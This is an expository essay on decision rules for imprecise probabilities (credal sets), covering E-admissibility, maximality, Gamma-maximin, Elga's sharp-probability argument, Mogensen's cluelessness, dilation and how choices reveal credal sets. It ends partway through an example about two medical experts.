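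Richard Bradley (2015), not the Seamus Bradley cited so far, keeps the single prior and changes the utilities. He argues that chances can have diminishing marginal value, so going from no chance of a prize to a one-third chance can be worth more than going from one third to two thirds. Suppose the value of a chance is its square root, and the person thinks the other 60 balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal probability. Betting on black then has an average value of 0.41, against 0.58 for red. "Red or yellow" averages 0.79, against 0.82 for "black or yellow". This person has the usual preferences and a definite probability of 1/3 for black. The claim that no prior fits these preferences therefore depends on the ordinary assumption that a 40 percent chance of 1 is worth exactly 0.4.

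### Is security an innocent tie-breaker?

Levi denies that security is a form of pessimism. He argues that the person has already used everything they believe about the probabilities before the second step, so the criterion can only express something they value. He doesn't require anyone to adopt it. He also regards security as a family of criteria, since one person may care about the lowest expected payoff and another about the worst possible payoff. This difference matters in the urn example because all four bets could pay nothing, so a concern for the worst possible payoff doesn't settle either choice.

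Steele finds this kind of two-step rule very plausible, but she questions whether the second step is as harmless as Levi suggests. She argues that the rule departs further from expected utility theory than a refusal to rank some options does. The urn gives one way to see the difference. If the ball is yellow, both bets pay nothing in the first choice and the prize in the second; the two choices are otherwise the same. Since the change is the same for both bets, it doesn't affect which bet is better under any given prior, so E-admissibility treats the two choices alike. But the extra prize raises the lower expectation of the bet on black by 2/3 and leaves that of the bet on red unchanged, which is enough to reverse a choice based on security.

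The word "tie-breaker" is also misleading because the options left after the first step usually aren't tied. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Mark Kaplan on the difference between being indifferent, which means judging two options equally good, and being undecided, which means making no such judgement. A small improvement to one option settles the choice for someone who is indifferent, but may leave someone who is undecided still undecided.

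Security can also override large improvements. Suppose the prize for black rises to $1 million while the prize for red stays at $100, and treat dollars as utility. The credal set still contains a prior that gives black zero probability. That prior supports red and keeps the lower expectation of the bet on black at zero, so security still selects red. If the person knows that the urn contains at least one black ball, security favours red until the prize for black passes $3,000. Under most of the priors in the set, choosing red in these cases gives up a great deal of expected utility. A criterion that requires this is better described as a strong attitude to uncertainty than as a way to break ties.

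### How much do the rules leave open?

The person doesn't have to use security as the secondary criterion, and another criterion can lead to a different choice. In Seamus Bradley's example of a coin of unknown bias, E-admissibility and maximality both permit either the bet that pays 1 for a single head or the one that pays 1.01 for ten heads in a row and 0.01 otherwise, so the choice depends on the secondary criterion.

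| Secondary criterion | One toss | Ten tosses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest lower expectation | 0 | 0.01 | ten tosses |
| Highest upper expectation | 1 | 1.01 | ten tosses |
| Smallest possible shortfall from the better bet | 0.01 | 0.69 | one toss |

Caution and optimism both lead to the bet that looks worse, because both depend only on the two extreme biases, where that bet is ahead by 0.01. Only the last criterion takes account of the biases in between. So when the first step is permissive, the choice depends heavily on the second, and a poor secondary criterion can require a bet that was merely permissible.

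Bradley thinks that permissiveness is tolerable because it grows with the width of the credal set. When the range is moderate, he says, ruling out options that some rival beats under every prior will often be enough to fix the choice. But evidence doesn't always narrow the range. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this problem, which is called belief inertia. Suppose a person regards every probability from 0 to 1 as permissible for some hypothesis. Priors of 0 and 1 stay the same whatever the evidence, and the priors between them still fill the whole interval after updating. If the range had started at 0.01 to 0.99, evidence 100 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false would have raised the lower end to about 0.50. Walley responds that complete ignorance is a trivial state of mind and of little use in practice, and that someone close to it can still learn from evidence.

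### Maximal cluelessness

Mogensen applies maximality to a choice where the range may be wide and hard to narrow. A donor can give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, or to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. The average wish costs about $7,500. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the bed nets save the life of a child under five for about $4,500. The choice looks easy to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good.

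Mogensen's argument has four steps.

1. Most of the difference in value between two donations lies in their effects over centuries and longer.
2. The evidence about those effects is too thin and conflicting to justify exact probabilities, so a reasonable donor has a credal set.
3. Maximality is plausible enough, as a rule for choosing with a credal set, that nobody can dismiss it.
4. Some prior in a reasonable credal set gives the Make-A-Wish donation the higher expected value.

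So a donor who follows maximality and cares only about the impartial good need not prefer either the bed nets or the wishes.

Most disagreement is likely to be about the fourth step. Mogensen points out that saving children's lives may raise the population or, by leading parents to have fewer children, lower it, and that either change could be good or bad. He also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, which implies a future of about $10^{16}$ lives. With that many lives at stake, a donation that saves one life does net harm if it raises the risk of extinction by more than one part in $10^{16}$. The credal set only has to include one prior that predicts an increase of that size. Mogensen admits he cannot prove that it should include one, and relies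 on the intuition that nobody is in a position to exclude such a prior.

With only two charities, E-admissibility gives the same verdict as maximality, but with more charities the verdicts can differ. Suppose that under some prior the bed nets do harm because they increase the population. A family planning charity that slows population growth would then probably do more good than either of the others. If some such alternative is better than the wishes under every prior that counts against the nets, then the wishes are not best under any prior, and E-admissibility forbids them. Maximality still permits them unless a single charity beats them under every prior.

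The case resembles Levi's two gambles. The wishes correspond to the option that pays nothing, which has supporting priors in the unfavourable version but none in the favourable one. Whether E-admissibility excludes the wishes depends on how much side effects reduce the benefits of the alternatives. Mogensen doubts that the evidence about those side effects is good enough to settle the matter. He says he is inclined to believe the usual conclusions of effective altruists, but he cannot find a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

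A donor could use a secondary criterion, such as picking the charity that does more good in the next few decades. That would favour the nets, and it fits Levi's description of secondary criteria as expressions of value. But an impartial donor has already counted that good in the total, and would need a reason to let it also decide between the charities.

The argument has continued on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Should you go with your best guess?* defends indeterminate beliefs over settling on a best guess, and reports that people who accept them are much of the way to finding cluelessness compelling. It distinguishes indeterminacy from distrust of exact numbers and from uncertainty about which model to use, because neither of those involves suspending judgement. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen’s Maximal Cluelessness* criticises Mogensen for understating the uncertainty, citing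 considerations nobody has thought of yet and the question of what alien civilisations would do if humanity were absent. It also objects that he never argues directly that maximality is better than trusting one's intuition. That objection is fair as far as it goes, since he defends the rule mainly by arguing that its competitors all have faults too, and he doesn't consider intuition as a competitor.

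Another forum post, *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, asked readers whether they rejected credal sets or maximality, and why. In a comment titled *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, one reader objected that a forecaster who gives a range of 10 to 40 percent should have combined their analysis into one number. Given only the range, this reader would weigh the two ends equally and use 25 percent. Someone replied that this is an objection to having a credal set at all, not to any rule for choosing with one. The reply is right, but the averaging could also be used later, as a secondary criterion for choosing among the permitted options.

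### Does the second step bring a probability back?

Suppose a person keeps their whole credal set but breaks every deadlock by using one favoured prior from it, such as the one in the middle. The option that does best under the favoured prior has a supporting prior, so the first step never removes it, and the second step always selects it. This person therefore makes exactly the same choices as someone who has only the favoured prior, and the rest of the credal set has no effect on what they choose.

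Security, by contrast, evaluates each option under the prior least favourable to it. In the urn, the bet on black does worst when there are no black balls, and the bet on "red or yellow" does worst when there are no yellow ones. No single prior accounts for both choices, which supports Levi's claim that security does not turn an indeterminate state of belief into a definite, pessimistic one.

Between these cases is the Hurwicz rule, in which the pessimism index $\alpha$ is the weight on an option's lower expectation. If $p(E)$ ranges from $l$ to $u$, the scores of a bet that pays 1 on E and a bet that pays 1 on not-E add up to

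$$1 + (1 - 2\alpha)(u - l)$$

If the scores were probabilities, they would add up to 1. Unless the range is a single point, they do so only when $\alpha$ is 1/2. With two states, the score is then the option's expected utility at the midpoint of the range, so a person who tries to be neutral between caution and optimism ends up acting on a definite probability. In the urn, this neutrality produces a tie in both choices, as $b = 1/3$ does.

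With security, $\alpha$ is 1. When $p(E)$ ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, the two scores are 0.25 each and add up to 0.5. Someone who uses security therefore chooses C over A and C over B, although no single prior supports both choices.

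## Can one prior support a whole sequence of choices?

No single prior supports both taking C over A and later taking C over B. If the payoffs are added together, someone who makes both choices is also certain to get less than they could have, because C taken twice pays 0.8, while A and B together pay 1 whether or not E happens. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga uses a pair of choices like this to argue that rational people have exact ("sharp") probabilities rather than credal sets.

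### Elga's two bets

Elga offers two bets on a hypothesis H, one straight after the other. In the table, $p$ is the probability of H.

| Bet | Payoff if H | Payoff if not H | Expected utility | Refusing is best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −10 | 15 | $15 - 25p$ | $p$ is at least 0.6 |
| Second | 15 | −10 | $25p - 10$ | $p$ is at most 0.4 |

With H in place of E, the first bet is B minus C and the second is A minus C, with the payoffs multiplied by 25.

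Suppose the credal set gives H any probability from 0.2 to 0.8. The prior with $p = 0.8$ supports refusing the first bet, and the prior with $p = 0.2$ supports refusing the second. A person who refuses both gains nothing, although accepting both would have paid 5 in either state.

Elga claims that a perfectly rational person will accept at least one of the bets, though not necessarily both, provided they know from the start that both will be offered and their view of H does not change in between. Refusing both yields nothing, whereas accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Someone who is 90 percent confident of H should refuse the first bet and accept the second, because the expected gain is then 12.5.

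No single prior supports turning down both bets, because $p$ would have to be both at least 0.6 and at most 0.4. Elga argues that no promising rule for credal sets rules out turning down both, and concludes that probabilities should be sharp. His argument depends on the claim that someone who turns down both bets is not perfectly rational. As Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Elga admits that he has no further argument for this claim. Elga asks readers to imagine such a person and agree.

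### Taking the other bet into account

Chandler mainly objects that Elga gives no reason to accept his claim about rationality over a slightly weaker one. On the weaker claim, a rational person will accept at least one bet if they are also certain that they will choose rationally at the second bet, will remember their first choice, and will have the same credal set. Chandler proves that under these conditions, someone who follows Gamma-maximin never refuses both bets. The proof relies on the point that someone who expects both offers should consider them together, as Levi said about R and the two gambles. Chandler also makes this point about Elga's reasoning, which evaluates each bet as if it were the only one.

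Let $l$ be the lowest probability of H in the credal set and $u$ the highest.

- If $l$ is above 0.4, a person who has refused the first bet will accept the second, because its lower expectation, $25l - 10$, is above zero.
- If $l$ is 0.4 or less, refusing the first bet has a lower expectation of at most 0. Under the prior with $p = l$, the second bet is worth nothing or less, so the person cannot expect to gain whatever they do next. If they accept the first bet, they can then accept the second and have 5 for certain, and they will refuse the second only if that has a lower expectation above 5. Accepting the first bet therefore guarantees at least 5, and Gamma-maximin requires it.

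With a range from 0.2 to 0.8, the person accepts both bets. Each has a lower expectation of −5 by itself, but someone who already holds the first can use the second to remove all the risk.

A similar argument shows that the optimistic rule, Gamma-maximax, also avoids refusing both bets, a question Chandler leaves open. If $u$ is above 0.4, an optimist who has refused the first bet accepts the second. If $u$ is 0.4 or less, the first bet is worth at least 5 under every prior in the set, while refusing it leads to nothing better than 0, so the optimist accepts the first bet.

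E-admissibility can permit both refusals even with foresight. The payoffs add up, so if the person expects to treat the second bet the same way in either case, accepting the first changes their expected total by $15 - 25p$. At $p = 0.8$ this is −5, which supports refusing. When the second bet arrives, the prior with $p = 0.2$ supports refusing that one too. Maximality also permits both refusals, since it permits everything that E-admissibility does. (Chandler's own proof uses a credal set with only two priors, one certain of H and one certain of its falsehood, and a person equally likely to accept or refuse the second bet. He calculates under the wrong prior, the one on which accepting the first bet is worth 10 and refusing it −5. The other prior gives the result he needs, −2.5 for accepting and 7.5 for refusing.)

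Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing from a point of view* (2025) describes a similar pair of bets on a tennis match and lists Gamma-maximin among the rules that can require a person to decline both. This is compatible with Chandler's proof. Gamma-maximin requires the person to decline both bets if they evaluate each one separately, because neither has a positive lower expectation, but not if they evaluate the two together.

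### Judging whole plans

Another response to Elga is to apply the rule once, at the start, to complete plans for both bets.

| Plan | Payoff if H | Payoff if not H | Expected utility | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | 5 | $p$ is from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Accept only the first | −10 | 15 | $15 - 25p$ | $p$ is at most 0.4 |
| Accept only the second | 15 | −10 | $25p - 10$ | $p$ is at least 0.6 |
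| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

All three rules now exclude refusing both, because accepting both is better under every prior. With the range from 0.2 to 0.8, E-admissibility and maximality permit each of the other three plans, and Gamma-maximin picks accepting both.

The argument for Elga's side is that nobody should choose a plan when another is certain to pay more. Chandler replies that the person never chooses among all four plans. At the first bet they can only accept or refuse, and by the second, two of the plans are no longer available. Someone able to bind themselves in advance could choose among all four, but Chandler holds that rationality does not require people to have that ability, because it cannot dictate which options they are given.

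Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, show that, for some rules, a person can find the permitted plans without comparing every plan at once. Their procedure starts with the last decisions, discards any continuation that the rule rejects there, and works back towards the first decision, comparing only the plans that remain. If the credal set is closed and convex, and every prior in it gives every state positive probability, this always gives the same plans for E-admissibility and maximality as comparing all of them at the start. For Gamma-maximin, the two methods can give different plans.

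With Elga's bets, the procedure discards nothing at the second bet, because accepting and refusing it each have a supporting prior. It then compares the four plans and discards the plan of refusing both bets. But a person can still abandon a plan halfway. Suppose they refuse the first bet as part of a plan to accept only the second. If they apply E-admissibility afresh when the second bet arrives, it permits them to refuse that one too. To benefit from judging whole plans, they have to stick to the plan they chose, which philosophers call resolute choice.

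Pettigrew lists other defences. One, which he credits to Seidenfeld, is that E-admissibility and maximality permit the loss but never require it, which makes them less objectionable than a rule that forces people to refuse both bets. But Elga claims that a rational person will accept at least one bet, and even permitting people to refuse both conflicts with that.

Another defence, from David Christensen, treats a person at two times as if they were two people. If two strangers each refused one of the bets, neither would be irrational, even though they could have gained 5 between them. This defence seems to excuse too much, because it would also excuse someone who refused the first bet because they were 90 percent sure of H and a minute later, with no new evidence, refused the second because they were 90 percent sure that H was false.

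### Turning down free information

A person with a single prior never expects to lose by receiving free information before they choose. They can ignore it and choose as they would have without it, and they will choose differently only if they then expect to do better.

Information often has value for someone with a credal set too. In an example from Huntley and Troffaes, a walker can buy a newspaper with a weather forecast before deciding whether to take a waterproof. With a single prior, the forecast is worth 1.2. If a tenth of the probability can be distributed in any way, the forecast is still worth at least 0.58 under every prior in the set, so the walker should buy it at a price of 0.5.

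Seidenfeld's 2004 paper comparing Gamma-maximin with E-admissibility describes a case where a person following Gamma-maximin turns down information they would be paid to receive. The probability of an event E ranges from 0.25 to 0.75 across the credal set. A contract depends on a fair coin that is independent of E under every prior. If the coin lands heads, the owner gets A, which pays 1 if E happens. If it lands tails, the owner gets B, which pays 1 if E does not happen. The person has two options.

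1. They can buy the contract for 0.40 before the coin lands.
2. They can see how the coin lands first, and receive 0.05 for doing so. They can then buy the contract for a net cost of 0.35, or decline it and keep the 0.05.

(The paper once prints the payment for looking as 0.5, but the other figures require 0.05.)

Someone who follows Gamma-maximin and reasons backwards starts with what they would do after seeing the coin. If it lands heads, the contract is A, and buying it has an expected utility of $p(E) - 0.35$. The lower expectation is −0.10, so they would keep the 0.05. If it lands tails, the contract is B, which also has a lower expectation of −0.10 after the cost, so they would again keep the 0.05. Looking at the coin is therefore worth 0.05 to them. Buying now is worth 0.10 under every prior, because the contract is an even mixture of A and B with an expected payoff of 0.5, so they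 buy without looking.

The table compares this with the other plans.

| Plan | Expected utility | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 0.10 | never |
| Look, then buy either way | 0.15 | $p(E)$ is from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Look, then buy only after heads | $0.5\,p(E) - 0.15$ | $p(E)$ is at least 0.6 |
| Look, then buy only after tails | $0.35 - 0.5\,p(E)$ | $p(E)$ is at most 0.4 |
| Look, then decline either way | 0.05 | never |

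Under every prior, looking and then buying whatever the result is better than buying now by 0.05. The person knows this, but also knows that after looking they would decline whatever the result. A prior with $p(E)$ of at most 0.4 supports declining after heads, and a prior with $p(E)$ of at least 0.6 supports declining after tails, but no single prior supports the plan to decline in both cases.

Foresight protects someone who uses Gamma-maximin from Elga's bets because they still hold the first bet when they decide about the second, and the two bets offset each other. Here, A and B offset each other only until the coin lands. If it lands heads, the earlier chance of receiving B no longer affects the choice.

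The coin carries no information about E, yet seeing how it lands makes the probability that the contract pays 1 less precise. Before the toss, that probability is 0.5 under every prior. After either result, it ranges from 0.25 to 0.75 across the priors. This widening is called dilation. Chandler notes that philosophers disagree about whether dilation is a fault in the standard method of updating a credal set, which updates each prior separately.

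The example also works when the coin may be biased. *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees* (Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos, 2005) allows any chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.5, and lets the person choose any of A, B and the safe payment after seeing the coin. The lower expectation of buying falls to 0.05, which equals the value of looking and taking the safe payment, so Gamma-maximin permits either. Under every prior, both are still worse than looking and then taking A after heads and B after tails.

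### Security and the least informative prior

Seidenfeld accepts that E-admissibility can also lead a person to refuse free information if they use security to choose among the permitted options. In his contract example, buying A and keeping the 0.05 are both E-admissible after heads, and the person keeps the money because that is the more secure option. The same happens with B after tails. The person therefore expects only 0.05 from looking and buys the contract first, as someone who follows Gamma-maximin does.

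He repairs this by choosing among the permitted options using the least informative prior in the credal set, which in this example gives E a probability of 0.5. After either result, buying the contract is then worth 0.15 and declining it is worth 0.05, so the person looks at the coin and buys.

The repair works because a person who favours one prior, whichever it is, chooses as if they had no others, and so never expects to lose by looking at free information. But they must keep updating that same prior. Suppose they learn something that is three times as likely if E is true as if it is false. The range moves from 0.25–0.75 to 0.5–0.9, and their favoured prior moves from 0.5 to 0.75. If they then switched to the least informative prior in the new range, they would be back at 0.5 and would have ignored the evidence, so the guarantee about free information would no longer hold.

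### Not knowing which decision comes next

Pettigrew thinks that examples like Elga's are too specific to show that a rule is bad, since a rule that does badly with one pair of bets might make up for it elsewhere. Judging a rule requires weighing its performance across the decisions a person might face, which is itself a choice under uncertainty. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, therefore asks whether a person who uses a rule to choose a decision rule, without knowing which decision they will face, is permitted to choose that same rule.

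If the answer is no, the rule is self-undermining. Pettigrew argues that a self-undermining rule cannot be correct, because using the rule that gives the right answers could never be irrational.

In Seidenfeld's example, a fair coin determines whether a person chooses between A and C or between B and C. Under Gamma-maximin, the person picks C from either menu, for an expected payoff of 0.4. A policy of taking A from the first menu and B from the second has an expected payoff of 0.5 under every prior. So a person who uses Gamma-maximin to choose a policy before the toss prefers this policy to the choices they would make by applying Gamma-maximin after the toss.

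The result depends on which decisions the person might face. Suppose instead that they know they will be offered a bet that pays 1 if E happens, at a price drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Under Gamma-maximin, they buy the bet when the price is below the lowest probability of E. No other policy has a greater lower expectation, so in this case Gamma-maximin also selects this policy when used to choose among policies.

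The 2023 draft reports that E-admissibility and maximality also undermine themselves. It compares them with a rule that maximises expected utility under the prior at the midpoint of the range. For a range from 0.3 to 0.6, two states and three options with unknown payoffs, the midpoint rule is expected to do better than either of them under every prior. E-admissibility is also expected to do better than maximality under every prior, so a maximalist would have reason to switch to E-admissibility.

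These comparisons need an assumption about what people do when a rule permits several options. The bet with an unknown price shows why. Suppose the probability of E ranges from $l$ to $u$, and the person tosses a coin whenever E-admissibility permits them both to buy and to refuse. They always buy at prices below $l$, never at prices above $u$, and half the time in between. Under every prior in the set, the midpoint rule does better by

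$$\frac{(u-l)^2}{8}$$

With a range from 0.25 to 0.75, the difference is about 0.03. Someone who always buys below a fixed price within the range avoids this problem, and E-admissibility permits that too.

Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, accordingly weaken the charge against E-admissibility and maximality. Both rules reject some of the policies that comply with them, but not all. (Their abstract claims that popular rules for credal sets "never straightforwardly undermine themselves". Their introduction says that Gamma-maximin does, for some kinds of uncertainty about the coming decision.)

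They show that E-admissibility permits a policy only if, with probability 1, a single prior supports whatever the policy picks. If $\mu(M)$ is the probability of facing menu $M$, and $s(M)$ is the option that the policy picks from it, the policy's expected utility under a prior $p$ is

$$\sum_M \mu(M)\,EU_p\bigl(s(M)\bigr)$$

For a given $p$, this is highest when $s(M)$ is the best option under $p$ on every menu the person might face. A prior therefore supports a policy only if it supports every pick the policy makes. In the coin case, E-admissibility permits picking C from each menu considered separately, but forbids a policy of picking C from both.

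Maximality reaches the same result when the person assigns exact probabilities to facing a wide enough variety of decisions. If they are certain to choose from A, B and C, maximality permits C. But if they might face many very similar menus, they could take A from half of them and B from the rest. This has nearly the same effect as a lottery between A and B, and it beats taking C every time.

A defender can accept these results and choose resolutely, picking one prior from the credal set and using it for every decision. Pettigrew says this amounts to a form of permissivism, the view that the same evidence can allow several exact probabilities and a person may adopt any of them. It is then hard to say how someone with a credal set differs from someone who has a single prior but could reasonably have chosen another.

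A defender can also question the assumption that the agent has exact probabilities for which decision will come next, since someone who has no exact probability for E may not have one for this either. Suppose that in the coin case the chance of facing A and C could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, independently of E. The policy of taking A from one menu and B from the other now has a lower expectation of 0.35, so Gamma-maximin recommends taking C from both and no longer undermines itself. Maximality also permits taking C from both, because no single alternative is better under every prior. E-admissibility still forbids it, since a prior that gives both menus some chance would need $p(E)$ to be 0.4 or less for one pick and 0.6 or more for the other.

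## How much of a credal set can choices reveal?

Under each of the three rules, a person's credal set determines which options they may choose. An observer sees the choice and tries to infer the credal set from it. How much the observer can learn depends on which rule the person follows and on whether the observer also knows which options the person ruled out.

### Paying to remove a loss

Suppose a severe storm would do damage worth $L$ to a house, and the owner can pay $c$ for a barrier that is certain to prevent the damage. The barrier does not affect the weather, so act-state independence holds if the states are "storm" and "no storm". The owner's probability of a storm, $p$, ranges from $l$ to $u$. Paying has expected utility $-c$ and declining has expected utility $-pL$, so they are equally good when $p = c/L$.

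With only two options, E-admissibility and maximality agree. They permit paying if $u$ is at least $c/L$, and declining if $l$ is at most $c/L$. Gamma-maximin compares $-c$ with the lowest expected utility of declining, which is $-uL$, so $l$ has no effect on the choice.

| What the owner does | What it shows under E-admissibility or maximality | What it shows under Gamma-maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | $u$ is at least $c/L$ | $u$ is at least $c/L$ |
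| Declines | $l$ is at most $c/L$ | $u$ is at most $c/L$ |

Suppose that the range is actually 1 to 20 percent and the damage is worth 100.

| Price | $c/L$ | E-admissibility or maximality | Gamma-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | must pay | must pay |
| 5 | 5% | may pay or decline | must pay |
| 30 | 30% | must decline | must decline |

At a price of 30 the owner declines under every rule, but what the observer can conclude depends on the rule. If the owner follows Gamma-maximin, the chance of a storm is at most 30 percent under every prior in the set. If the owner follows E-admissibility, the observer learns only that the chance is 30 percent or less under at least one prior, which would also be true if the range ran from 1 to 90 percent.

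An observer who does not know which of the three rules the owner follows can still draw the conclusions that follow from maximality, because E-admissible options and Gamma-maximin choices are all maximal. If the owner pays, the top of the range is at least $c/L$, and if the owner declines, the bottom is at most $c/L$.

A secondary criterion can make a refusal more informative. An owner who follows E-admissibility and then picks the more secure option pays whenever the top of the range is above $c/L$, as under Gamma-maximin. An owner who instead picks the permitted option with the higher upper expectation pays only if the bottom of the range is at least $c/L$.

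### What someone chose and what they would have permitted

Under E-admissibility, choosing an option shows that the credal set contains at least one supporting prior for it. Adding other priors doesn't remove that one, so if each of a person's choices has a supporting prior, all of them are compatible with a credal set that contains every prior. Choices can therefore establish a minimum width for the range of probabilities in the credal set, but never a maximum.

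Suppose the owner pays for the barrier when it costs 15 but, with the same view of the weather, declines it when it costs 3. If they follow E-admissibility, their range must include everything from 3 to 15 percent. An owner who always pays below 5 and always declines above 5 looks as if they have a single prior of 5 percent, but they could have the full range of 1 to 20 percent and habitually use the 5 percent prior from it.

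To put outer limits on the range, the observer has to know which options the owner ruled out. If declining is not permissible at a price of 0.5, the bottom of the range is above 0.5 percent. If paying is not permissible at a price of 30, the top is below 30 percent. An observer who knew which options the owner permits at every price could find both ends of the range, because both options are permissible exactly when the price is between 1 and 20.

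Theorists describe this richer kind of data with a choice function, which assigns to each menu the set of options the person has not rejected. *Archimedean Choice Functions* explains that several options may remain because the person cannot rule out any more, not because they are choosing all of them. An observer could ask the person to list the acceptable options, or have them give the list to someone else who picks from it, but neither method penalises a careless answer.

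### Finding the set from prices

An observer can learn more from the choices of someone who follows Gamma-maximin. Given a choice between an option and a sure amount, this person takes the sure amount if it is above the option's lower expectation and takes the option if the sure amount is below it. The observer can therefore find the lower expectation by varying the sure amount. For example, the homeowner switches from paying to declining at a price of 20, which shows that the top of the range is 20 percent.

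The observer can't learn the bottom of the range from the owner's choices about the barrier, however many prices the observer tries. To find it, the observer can offer a ticket that pays 100 if the storm comes. An owner who already has the barrier will pay at most 1 for the ticket, because the ticket's lower expectation is 1. The observer must know what else the owner has at stake, since without the barrier the ticket would offset the loss from a storm and be worth up to 20.

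With more than two states, the range of probabilities for each state does not determine the credal set. Consider a credal set that contains (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and every average of the two. A larger set contains every prior that gives state 1 a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, state 2 between 0.3 and 0.5, and state 3 between 0.1 and 0.5. Both sets have the same range for each state. But in the smaller set state 2 is always more probable than state 1 by 0.1, so an option that pays 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2 has a lower expectation of −0.1, while in the larger set its lower expectation is −0.3.

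An option's lower expectation rules out every prior that gives the option a lower expected value. Once the observer has ruled out priors in this way for every option, those that remain are exactly the closed, convex credal set, because a hyperplane separates any prior outside such a set from it, and each hyperplane corresponds to an option and a sure amount.

The observer can also check whether a list of prices could be lower expectations. *Archimedean Choice Functions* quotes a theorem of Walley's that prices for every option are the lower expectations of some set of priors exactly when they meet three conditions. An option's price must be at least its worst payoff, multiplying the payoffs by a positive number must multiply the price by the same number, and the price of two options together must be at least the sum of their separate prices. The homeowner's prices meet the third condition,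 since the lower expectations of the ticket (1) and the uninsured loss (−20) sum to −19, and holding both is worth 0 for certain.

### Which sets can each rule tell apart?

Two different credal sets can permit the same options on every menu, so an observer who knows all the options a person permits may still be unable to identify that person's credal set. Each row of the table compares two credal sets and shows whether some menu would distinguish them.

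| The two credal sets | Gamma-maximin | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two different sets that are closed and convex | yes | yes | yes |
| $p(\text{heads})$ above 0.5, or at least 0.5 | no | yes | yes |
| A triangle of priors without one point on its edge, or with it | no | no | yes |
| Two experts' priors, or those two and all their averages | no | no | yes |

For the coin, the choice is between a bet that pays 1 on heads and a sure 0.5. If every prior puts the chance of heads above 0.5, with 0.5 as the lower limit, E-admissibility and maximality forbid the sure payment. If the set also contains 0.5, they permit it, because the two options tie under that prior. Gamma-maximin treats the options as equal in both cases because it compares only the lower limits of their expected payoffs.

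The triangle comes from an example by Schervish and colleagues with three states, whose probabilities are $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. Both sets lie in the triangle where $p_1$ is at most 1/3 and $p_2$ is at most $2p_1$. Along the edge where $p_2 = 2p_1$, one set leaves out every prior with $p_1$ of 0.2 or less. The other leaves out only those with $p_1$ below 0.2, so it includes the point D, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The menu has three options.

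| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bet on state 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $p_1$ |
| G | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | $0.2 - 2p_1 + p_2$ |

G does as well as the sure payment only if $p_2$ is at least $2p_1$, so the only priors in the triangle that can make G optimal are on that edge. G is worth 0.2 there, so it does as well as the bet on state 1 only if $p_1$ is at most 0.2. The only prior in either set that meets both conditions is D, where all three options are worth 0.2. G is therefore E-admissible exactly when the set contains D.

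Maximality permits G in both cases. G ties with the sure payment on the rest of the edge, which both sets include, and beats the bet on state 1 when $p_1$ is small. G is still permitted if we add lotteries, because a lottery with any chance of the bet does worse than G when $p_1$ is close enough to zero.

No other menu would help someone who sees only a maximalist's verdicts tell the two sets apart. The priors under which two options tie form a straight line across the triangle, and one option beats the other throughout a set only if the whole set lies on one side of that line without touching it. Because D is in the middle of an edge, a line that touches the set at D without crossing it must run along that edge, so it also touches priors that both sets contain.

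(Schervish and colleagues print D as (0.2, 0.2, 0.4), which does not add up to 1, and later drop the minus sign from G's first payoff. They also suggest finding which other points on the edge belong to the set by slightly lowering or raising G's payoff in state 2. This does not work. With the lower payoff, no point on the edge supports G except the corner where state 3 is certain. With the higher payoff, priors just inside the triangle support G whichever edge points the set contains.)

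Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, give a menu that tests whether any particular prior is in the set. Take a prior $p$ that gives every state a positive probability, and let $m$ be the smallest of those probabilities. The menu contains a sure payment of $m$ and, for each state $j$, a bet that pays $m/p_j$ in that state and nothing otherwise. (If $p$ gives some states zero probability, the bets on those states need different payoffs.)

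For D, this means a sure payment of 0.2 and three separate bets, which pay 1 on state 1, 0.5 on state 2 and 0.5 on state 3. All four options are worth 0.2 under D. Any other prior gives some state a higher probability than D does, which makes the bet on that state worth more than 0.2. So D is the only prior that supports the sure payment, and E-admissibility permits the sure payment exactly when D is in the credal set.

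Since there is such a menu for every prior, E-admissibility gives different verdicts for any two different sets, whether or not they are closed or convex. If someone who follows E-admissibility takes the sure payment even once, D must be in their credal set. Taking one of the bets reveals much less about the set.

With two states, a menu of A, B and a sure 0.5 tests whether 0.5 is in the set. De Bock's example of a set that is not closed comes from a person who is certain that a coin is unfair but does not know which way it is biased, so their set contains every chance of heads except 0.5. For this set, E-admissibility permits A and B but not the sure 0.5, whereas maximality permits all three.

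These tests need exact payoffs. If the person values the sure payment at 0.501 rather than 0.5, any prior from 0.499 to 0.501 supports choosing it, so the choice no longer shows that 0.5 is in the set. Two sets that differ only in whether they contain a particular boundary point are distinct in theory, but an observer who has to estimate utilities could hardly tell them apart.

A set that is not convex can be much easier to detect. Seidenfeld and colleagues describe two medical experts who disagree about whether a patient has an allergy and whether the day will be sunny, but who both treat the two as independent. One expert gives the allergy a probability of 0.4 and sun 0.2, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.8. The last column shows the average of the two experts' priors.

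| Treatment | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Halfway average |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, which works if there is no allergy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| T2, which works if there is an allergy | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
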